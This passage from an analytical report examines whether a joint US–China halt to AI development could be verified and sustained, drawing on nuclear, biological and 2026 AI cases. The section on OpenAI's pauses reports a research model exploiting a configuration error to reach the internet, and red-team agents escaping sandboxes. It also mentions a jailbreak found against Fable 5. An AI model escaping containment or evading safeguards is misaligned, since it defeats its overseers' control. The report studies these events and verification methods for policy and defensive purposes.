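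The moratorium banned only tests, so either side could prepare to resume them. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. The United States set off a small underground explosion on 15 September but held no atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962. Much of that delay was political, because Kennedy worried about world opinion and needed Britain's permission to use Christmas Island.

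American advisers disagreed about whether the United States had to respond in kind. Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought its security depended on atmospheric tests. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought the tests would be useful but the country would be safe without them. The British government was very reluctant to resume testing, and Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* finds no strong lobbying for tests from its military or atomic scientists. So the end of a joint stop didn't by itself mean that the other countries had to race. Kennedy decided to respond in kind after weighing military advice against the political harm.

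### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. His advisers saw little military use for these weapons in a country that already had nuclear ones, and they worried that an American programme would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale.

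The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The treaty bans developing or possessing biological weapons but has no inspection system. Within about two years, the Soviet leadership had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that expanded the country's existing weapons programme and applied the new genetics to it. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

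In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention but couldn't prove it. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme from Western governments for about 15 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

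Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme. If that was the main reason the Soviet Union continued its own programme, it was competing with one that no longer existed, and inspections of American laboratories might have changed Soviet leaders' minds. But Soviet military planners may have wanted the weapons whatever the United States did, since their programme was already decades old when the Americans renounced theirs in 1969.

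The United States lost very little by giving up biological weapons alone, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A country that believed AI would decide the balance of power couldn't count on a similar substitute. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, which killed Soviet citizens, is closer to the AI case because it shows how a country that continues in secret can cause the disaster that the other country stopped to avoid.

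### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten American colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours.

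Berg and his colleagues had no authority over foreign laboratories, but researchers abroad followed their request to pause, and nobody is known to have openly defied it. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists from more than a dozen countries, including the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment rules for riskier experiments.

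Several things made this pause easier than a halt to AI development. It covered only a few experiments, and the scientists knew roughly when they would decide how to resume. Biologists were rewarded for publishing results, and publication would have revealed that they had ignored the pause. There was no industry with products to sell, since Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, did not open until 1976. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar to argue that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

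The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments worked among scientists who published. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, was getting started in the same years, and its scientists worked in secret. Scientists who never intended to publish had little to fear from their colleagues' disapproval, so the good record of the open laboratories is weak evidence of how military ones behaved.

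### Anthropic's suspended models

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable the models for every customer to comply. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a government partner had found it, and that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

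The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, so for part of June the public could not use either company's newest models.

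The order left Anthropic free to develop new models, so this case can show whether foreign companies gained customers, but not whether they would catch up with a leader that had stopped development.

Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, immediately took advantage of the suspension by announcing that it would launch its most advanced model, GLM-5.2, and let anyone download it. Thorbecke reports in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Zhipu chose 5:21 as the launch time, apparently because Anthropic had said that the order arrived at 5:21 pm. Zhipu's shares surged. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, likewise describes the suspension as an opening for Chinese companies. But Zhipu must already have trained the model, so the suspension can only have affected when and how Zhipu sold it.

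GLM-5.2 soon gained users. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that by 3 July it ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Some experts said the American restrictions had increased demand, but the model also cost about a sixth as much as the leading American ones. AI Central's *The Undercut* reports that the model's daily use on Vercel, a platform for web developers, grew 27-fold in the first week, though any popular new model grows quickly from a small base.

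Longer-term figures show that price was already drawing American companies to Chinese models. Citing CNBC, Global Times' *Chinese AI-powered large-language models gain traction among foreign firms* (2026) reports that Chinese models had handled more than 30% of American companies' use of OpenRouter every week since 8 February, four months before the suspension. The average over the previous year was 11%. The share peaked at 46%, in June according to AI Central. The suspension may explain some of the rise from 30% to 46%, but it can't explain how the share reached 30%. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most companies.

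Anthropic didn't lose all these customers for good. In July, a founder of the delivery company DoorDash said the company used a Chinese model for simpler work and Fable for the hardest. Foreign politicians may remember the episode for longer. Thorbecke quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urging his country to diversify after the cut-off. David Sacks concluded that the United States couldn't risk slowing its companies down.

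There is no sign that Chinese research sped up. Zhipu's founder said in June that the company could match Fable by the end of the year, which would put it about as far behind as Chinese companies usually are. Zhipu's next flagship model is already late. The suspension also kept Chinese developers from distilling the two models, but 18 days was too short for any effect on their progress to show.

### OpenAI's training pauses

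OpenAI's pauses came closer to a halt in development. In early August, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company concluded that its next model, Astra, might have what it calls critical cyber capabilities. Such a model could attack well-defended systems without human help, according to *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued. OpenAI moved safety research into its new, more secure environments first, so the pause was partly a shift from capability work to safety work.

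OpenAI made resuming conditional on its own safeguards being good enough, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman said that the industry had to coordinate on shared safety standards but that OpenAI was acting alone for now, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also felt it was urgent to prepare for the same capabilities appearing elsewhere. OpenAI gave no timetable for resuming the remaining work on Astra, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*.

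OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training and internal use of its most capable models. The company said it resumed after 11 days, on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to escape and reach the internet, some through previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. Foreign laboratories that use the same software can install the repairs too, so even a short pause by one company produced some safety knowledge that its rivals could use.

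No Chinese developer is known to have paused in response, but nobody had offered Chinese companies a deal or asked them to match these pauses. OpenAI stopped to repair its own security and would have resumed regardless of what Chinese companies did.

The pauses, about 25 days in total, were also too short for their effect on the American lead to be measurable. Even if they had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, the company would have lost less than a month, and the uncertainty in Epoch AI's score for a single model can exceed three months. The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more over time. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it monitors. A company that needed 20% more compute for everything would lose about 0.9 months of its lead by IFP's conversion of compute into months, slightly more than it would from both pauses. OpenAI's actual loss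 should be smaller because it monitors only part of its work.

### What carries over to a national stop

| Who stopped | How long | Condition | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, nuclear tests, 1958 | 6 months | Free to resume if others continued | Continued testing, then offered a joint stop |
| Soviet Union, United States and Britain, nuclear tests, 1958–61 | 34 months | Each stopped if the others did | The Soviet Union resumed first, then the others |
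| United States, biological weapons, from 1969 | Permanent | None | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and expanded its programme in secret |
| Biologists, some DNA experiments, 1974–75 | 7 months | Until scientists had agreed on safety rules | Observed the pause in open laboratories |
| Anthropic, access to two models, June 2026 | 18 days | Until the government approved | Zhipu competed for its users |
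| OpenAI, some training, August 2026 | 2 weeks, longer for some work | Until its safeguards improved | No known pause in return |
| OpenAI, training of its most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days | Until its safeguards improved | No known pause in return |

These cases are too few and too different to show how often rivals reciprocate, but some did. The Soviet halt in 1958 helped to bring about a joint stop, and biologists abroad observed the DNA pause. However, the American example did not persuade the Soviet Union to end its biological weapons programme.

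The test moratorium is the most relevant case, because it involved two rival states and a technology that both considered vital to their security. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that a conditional AI pause would fail as soon as one side suspected the other of cheating. The test moratorium survived such suspicions, although they made a permanent treaty harder to reach. It ended when one government decided it had more to gain from testing, and its rival could see at once that the moratorium was over.

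Commercial value makes a stop to AI development harder to sustain than a halt to bomb testing, which didn't lose anyone customers. Zhipu was advertising for Anthropic's users within days. This pressure is weaker if a government stops development at all its companies but lets them keep selling existing models, as the stop considered here would.

None of the cases tests whether a follower slows down when it runs out of discoveries to copy. A test would require all the leading American companies to halt long enough for the effect to show up in Chinese models, probably six months or more. Until that happens, the cases give no reason to raise or lower the catch-up times in Gan's model.

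AI training is also much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion. Chinese readers learned of OpenAI's two-week August pause within hours of its announcement, but the pause had already ended. After the September pause, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A foreign company that had stopped in response and relied on OpenAI's announcements would have stayed idle for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

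## How much monitoring a joint stop needs, and how long it can last

A country that stops only while its rival does has to find out in time if the rival secretly restarts. The model used for the catch-up times above also estimates how much monitoring this takes, what two countries would pay for it, and when it stops being worth the price.

### The gain from stopping together

In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe worldwide. If both countries stop for 12 months and continue their safety research, the risk falls to 27%. The leader could reduce it to 29% by stopping alone, so the follower's cooperation adds little in the first year. Cooperation matters more after that, because a leader that stops alone has to restart by month 12 or lose its lead, while a joint stop preserves the gap between the countries for as long as it holds. A joint stop lowers the risk to 7% if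 it lasts 24 months, 2.3% at 36 months, and 1.5% at 48 months. The fourth year lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, so by then the harm from delay may well exceed the benefit.

These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If it does not, the risk is still 79% even with a 24-month joint stop.

The follower's weaker safety work can add risk even with a rescue. If the dangerous period of development lasts 36 months instead of 18, a 36-month joint stop leaves a risk of 10.3%, and 8.9 percentage points of that come from the follower. If the agreement requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, the risk falls to 1.5%.

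### Deterring a secret advance

Gan models a single round of decisions, on a date when the two countries review their agreement. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stop or advance in secret. If one country advances, the monitors may discover this within the response window, which is the time the other country has before the advance becomes decisive. The other country can then restart its programme or keep waiting.

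| Outcome for a country | Payoff before monitoring costs |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries stop | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

The payoffs are calculated from chosen values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one advances secretly without being detected and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and stopping subtracts 0.2. Stopping together is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that makes it. Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

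Monitoring turns a secret advance into a gamble. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time. If the monitors find out, its rival restarts and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of a race. Suppose the monitors would discover an advance at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they miss it throughout a response window of w months is e^(−mw), so stopping is at least as good as cheating if

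2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw), or m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

When the stop begins, the window is 12 months long, so the countries need monitoring that produces 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, the monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret advance and would have only a 32% chance of discovering it within the window. That chance is enough to deter cheating because a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

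A government might want more protection than this, because a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Keeping that chance below 10% would take six times as much monitoring, or 0.19 findings a month.

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 for every finding a month, so the most they will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The monitoring that deters cheating costs 0.86 at the start, already more than half the gain. The stricter standard would cost 5.2, and both countries would refuse it. The least monitoring that deters cheating equals the most they will pay for when

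0.383/w = 0.056, which gives w = 6.89 months.

With a shorter window, the two countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

During the stop, both countries keep adding chips to serve their customers. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more compute and closes the gap faster. The time the follower would need to catch up, which is also the time the leader would have to respond, therefore shrinks even if nobody cheats.

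| Months since the stop began | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed a month | Payoff from stopping, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when its value falls to 1.0, the value of a race. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that date, but the amount needed would leave both countries worse off than racing.

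Inspectors must also find violations faster as the stop goes on. A one-year limit for detecting any violation is suitable at the start, but a follower that begins cheating in month 12 catches up in 8.6 months. Inspectors who discover the cheating ten months after it begins would meet the limit, but the follower would already have caught up.

Gan assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower passes it. This may be too strict, because the leader could still restart on schedule and finish first, as in the simulation of a 36-month halt by the leader alone. A secret advance by this follower is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for an attack or blackmail.

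### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower expects 40% of the control after a race instead of 50% | 2.9 |
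| Countries are equally capable, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |

The example assumes a planned stop of 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, when too little time remains before the scheduled restart for a cheating follower to catch up. That is still far shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

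A follower with more compute leaves less time to respond. Gan's follower has less than a fiftieth of the leader's compute. Interpolating between the published results suggests the agreement would last about nine months if the leader had 16 times as much compute as the follower, which is IFP's ratio for the top American and Chinese laboratories. With a ratio of five it would last about two months, and with a ratio of two it could not start. Deterring a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the original example, though the two countries could at least begin an agreement if monitoring cost half as much.

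If the countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement can then work only if a small lead isn't decisive. It can't start if a six-month lead is decisive, but it lasts until month 5.7 if a decisive lead is nine months and until month 22.8 if it is 18 months.

A bigger lead gives the leader more time to respond but may also make the follower less willing to cooperate. A follower that expects to do badly in a race gains less by stopping and more by cheating if the agreement keeps it behind. That is why the date falls to month 2.9 when the follower expects 40% of the control. Salib similarly argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it behind permanently. Gan doesn't combine the two effects, so the model can't show what size of lead would be best for an agreement.

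The follower also has to worry about a secret advance by the leader, and the main example assumes the follower would have 12 months to respond to one. If that response time shrank as compute grew, it would become the tighter limit and end the agreement at month 12.4.

Equal safety research makes the joint stop more valuable without making cheating more attractive. In the simulations, it lowers the risk that remains after a 36-month joint stop by 32%, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the payoff from stopping together from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Checking the safety research may raise the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer than the original one if the increase is below 27%.

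### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

Deterrence depends on the threat to restart. In the example, a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it will restart. But the game uses a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, while the simulations use 80%. At 80%, restarting is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. Waiting is worth at least 0, even if it is just as dangerous, because it avoids most of the cost of development. The leader would therefore rather let the follower win than race, and because the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring can deter it from cheating.

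Safety research during the stop gradually makes a race less deadly. When Gan uses the simulated risks in the game, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement is worthwhile only from then until month 10.4. The two countries would have to get through the first six months without a credible threat.

If the risk is lower, at 25% for a leader alone and 28% worldwide in a race, the threat to restart is believable from the first day. But stopping gains so little that neither country will pay for monitoring beyond month 0.1, or beyond month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

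Two things can still deter cheating when a race would be very dangerous. A country that discovers cheating could punish the cheat by cutting off trade or chips, without restarting its own dangerous project. The cheat's project also endangers the cheat itself. With the game's values, and a 2.3% risk of catastrophe if both stop, a secret advance with more than about a 29% risk would be worse for the cheat than stopping, even if nobody ever discovered it. The threat to restart matters most when the follower thinks it can advance alone fairly safely.

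The dates in this model are only illustrative, because no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Changing the assumed cost of monitoring can also extend the agreement by about a year or prevent it altogether. Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, but real monitors make mistakes, and a false alarm could start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. On the other hand, the countries in the game can't renegotiate, and a country that starts cheating can't stop. Governments that expected to renew an agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating.

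### Inspection as a threat to security

The price of monitoring in the game is an ordinary expense, such as inspectors' salaries and equipment. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this expense is usually negligible compared with the costs of arming and war, and that the real obstacle is that access that lets inspectors confirm a state's compliance may also show them how to attack it. Sometimes no deal can reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has seen.

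In their model, if inspection reveals nothing of military value, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the other side would learn of any cheating immediately and respond as it would have without a deal. It therefore loses nothing by agreeing, and both sides save the cost of an arms race.

Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The places they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

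Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections. Britain refused to be inspected, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen.

During the Cold War, better satellites made the SALT I limits possible. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also covered mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators settled on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

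If Coe and Vaynman are right about budgets, the assumption that monitoring uses up more than half the gain from stopping is much too pessimistic, and an agreement could last far longer than 18.9 months. The assumption looks more realistic if it includes lost secrets, but those secrets also help the country that learns them. If they raise its payoff from a successful secret advance from 3.2 to 3.7, the response window has to be at least 10.6 months instead of 6.9, and the agreement lasts only about five months.

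The trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets could be severe in AI data centres, because the same buildings may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the wider dilemma that states want to restrain a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that better instruments don't necessarily solve the problem, because information that proves compliance can also give the other side a military advantage.

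According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equal and vulnerable. Countries that expect AI to produce a lasting monopoly may not have that reason for restraint.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could reveal only whether a state is complying, provided both sides trust it to be impartial and to keep spies out. Monitoring from outside a country's territory does more to avoid exposing other information. For AI, this works best with large data centres, because they are hard to hide.

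### Counting chips and checking data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They expect hidden sites to be the weak point.

At a known site, inspectors can start with simple checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes counting chips by their unique identifiers and comparing a site's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that governments could use physical inspections now, although these take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

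A joint stop is harder to monitor if companies can go on serving customers, because monitors must then tell training from ordinary use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could do this. Training alternates between heavy calculation and communication about once a second, so its power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute samples. Against the best disguise they tried, it still caught at least 87% of runs within a day, and in small-scale tests the disguised runs needed roughly two to nearly four times as much compute. But the power data were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector.

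If real meters came close to these results, monitoring known sites would give a far higher chance of discovery within a year than the 32% the agreement game requires. False alarms would be a bigger concern. The daily test wrongly flags about one innocent run in a thousand, so inspectors who applied it to 100 honest data centres would get a false alarm roughly every ten days. An alarm could therefore justify a closer look, but not resuming development.

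Other designs would monitor the data that chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both sides could trust to record traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checks. The design is still schematic.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Those that rely on people could start soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. It will probably be possible to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

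Tracking new chips is easier than finding old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is technically feasible today to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site.

This could make a joint stop last much longer. The response window in Gan's model shrinks because the secret project's compute keeps doubling, and the project uses all the compute that the follower would normally spend on research. If no new chips could reach hidden sites, a project confined to those sites would be small and would stop growing. With a tenth of the compute, the follower's own research would run at about a third of its usual speed. By the simple catch-up formula, the follower would then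 need almost 20 months to catch up instead of 12, even if it could copy as easily as before.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. Satellites can usually find a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, because it draws some 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit inside a shipping container. Outsiders can't rule out that a government has hidden a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger site would be difficult to conceal.

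Better algorithms would make each hidden chip more dangerous. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. So a stop of more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including code reviews, search warrants and protection for whistleblowers, but some aren't ready to use and others may prove undesirable.

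The date of the stop therefore also affects verification. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by running, without a large training run. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and nobody could prove to a rival that every copy had been deleted. The stop in Gan's model begins just as AI becomes able to automate the engineering side of that research, so an earlier agreement would leave less for inspectors to find.

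If nothing else convinces the other side that a country has stopped, the country can switch off its chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that they stay off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require this wherever inspectors can't verify how chips are used. Switching chips off ends the income and services they provide, so the country loses far more than it would under a stop that leaves existing systems running.

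Military data centres are the hardest case because a government may refuse to let a rival count the chips there, let alone see what they run. If the agreement exempts these sites, each side could move its secret work into them, but including them would send inspectors into the places where both governments have the most to hide.

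## Proposed agreements and the states that stay out

Inspectors need agreed terms to check compliance against, and by late 2026 the American and Chinese governments had not negotiated any for stopping AI development. Researchers have drafted two detailed agreements. One would let development continue slowly under shared rules, and the other would halt it until safety research catches up, which could take decades.

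### Plan A: slow development in the open

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the project's announcement. The scenario assumes that the American government chooses wisely and that every other country, including China, follows its own interests.

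The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with project head Daniel Kokotajlo, the authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo would still put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

The deal begins with both countries declaring their chips and halting new training runs. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, describes the next steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts, and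 pause for roughly five years while AI systems at that level work on safety. If the safety problems remain unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Alexander gives three reasons for not planning a much longer stop. Treaties rarely last, and the START agreements on nuclear weapons broke down after a few decades. A secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips might gain a decisive advantage after just over ten years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous systems on equipment that nobody could track.

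The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because companies would have to publish how they train their models. In return, China would accept a lasting but much smaller American advantage in compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, gives the shares of world compute before the deal as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else, and the shares by 2040 as 35%, 20% and 45%. The American share would fall from ten times China's to less than twice China's, and other countries would gain most.

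To agree to a deal, China would have to believe that it was losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, so it may not see a lag of about eight months in AI models as a threat to its survival. One of the plan's authors replied that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States might want one instead. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe that time is on their side, and that they would refuse a deal as long as they believe this.

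### Chips that a rival can destroy

Plan A allows countries to keep building data centres for economic growth and safety research. If the deal collapsed, they would resume the race with far more chips than they had when the deal began. Plan A therefore proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's new chips. One method is a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a code from the rival country. Another is to build the new data centres where the rival can easily seize them. The United States would build in Mongolia and China would build in Canada, or they would use other countries willing to host them. Kokotajlo thinks that seizing a site in Mongolia would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres near Washington.

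Davidson doubts that this is enough. By his reading of the project's figures, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes AI improve itself about five times as fast. A leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040.

How much the extra chips matter depends on how dangerous AI development would be without a deal. If rapid self-improvement is almost certain to be fatal anyway, speeding it up can't make the outcome much worse. But if a chip shortage would otherwise have kept progress slow and fairly safe, the extra chips could cause the disaster that the deal was meant to prevent.

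Davidson worries most that a government would not carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it strikes. In Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy its chips in return. The punishing country would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Kokotajlo answers that punishment should be this harmful to the country that carries it out, so that governments use it only to prevent something they fear more, and nobody destroys data centres over a tariff. He concedes that if other countries were worried but not terrified, one country could probably go ahead with superintelligence unpunished. Gan's monitoring game has the same weakness when a race would be very dangerous.

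Davidson would instead start by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable but sees two drawbacks: nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and the safest AI designs may need ten times as much compute as the most efficient ones. Mistakes would be easier to correct under Davidson's proposal, though, because governments would find it far easier to add chips later than to persuade companies to scrap them.

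The plan also has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider it safe but American regulators don't, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until both ban it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would resolve such disagreements. The author who replied said the project would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present race.

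### The MIRI draft: a halt until safety is solved

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, wants to stop much earlier. Its 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

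The United States and China would run MIRI's proposed agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. They might lift the restrictions once safety researchers had succeeded for years, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. MIRI admits that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead in AI, forgoing useful AI and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors.

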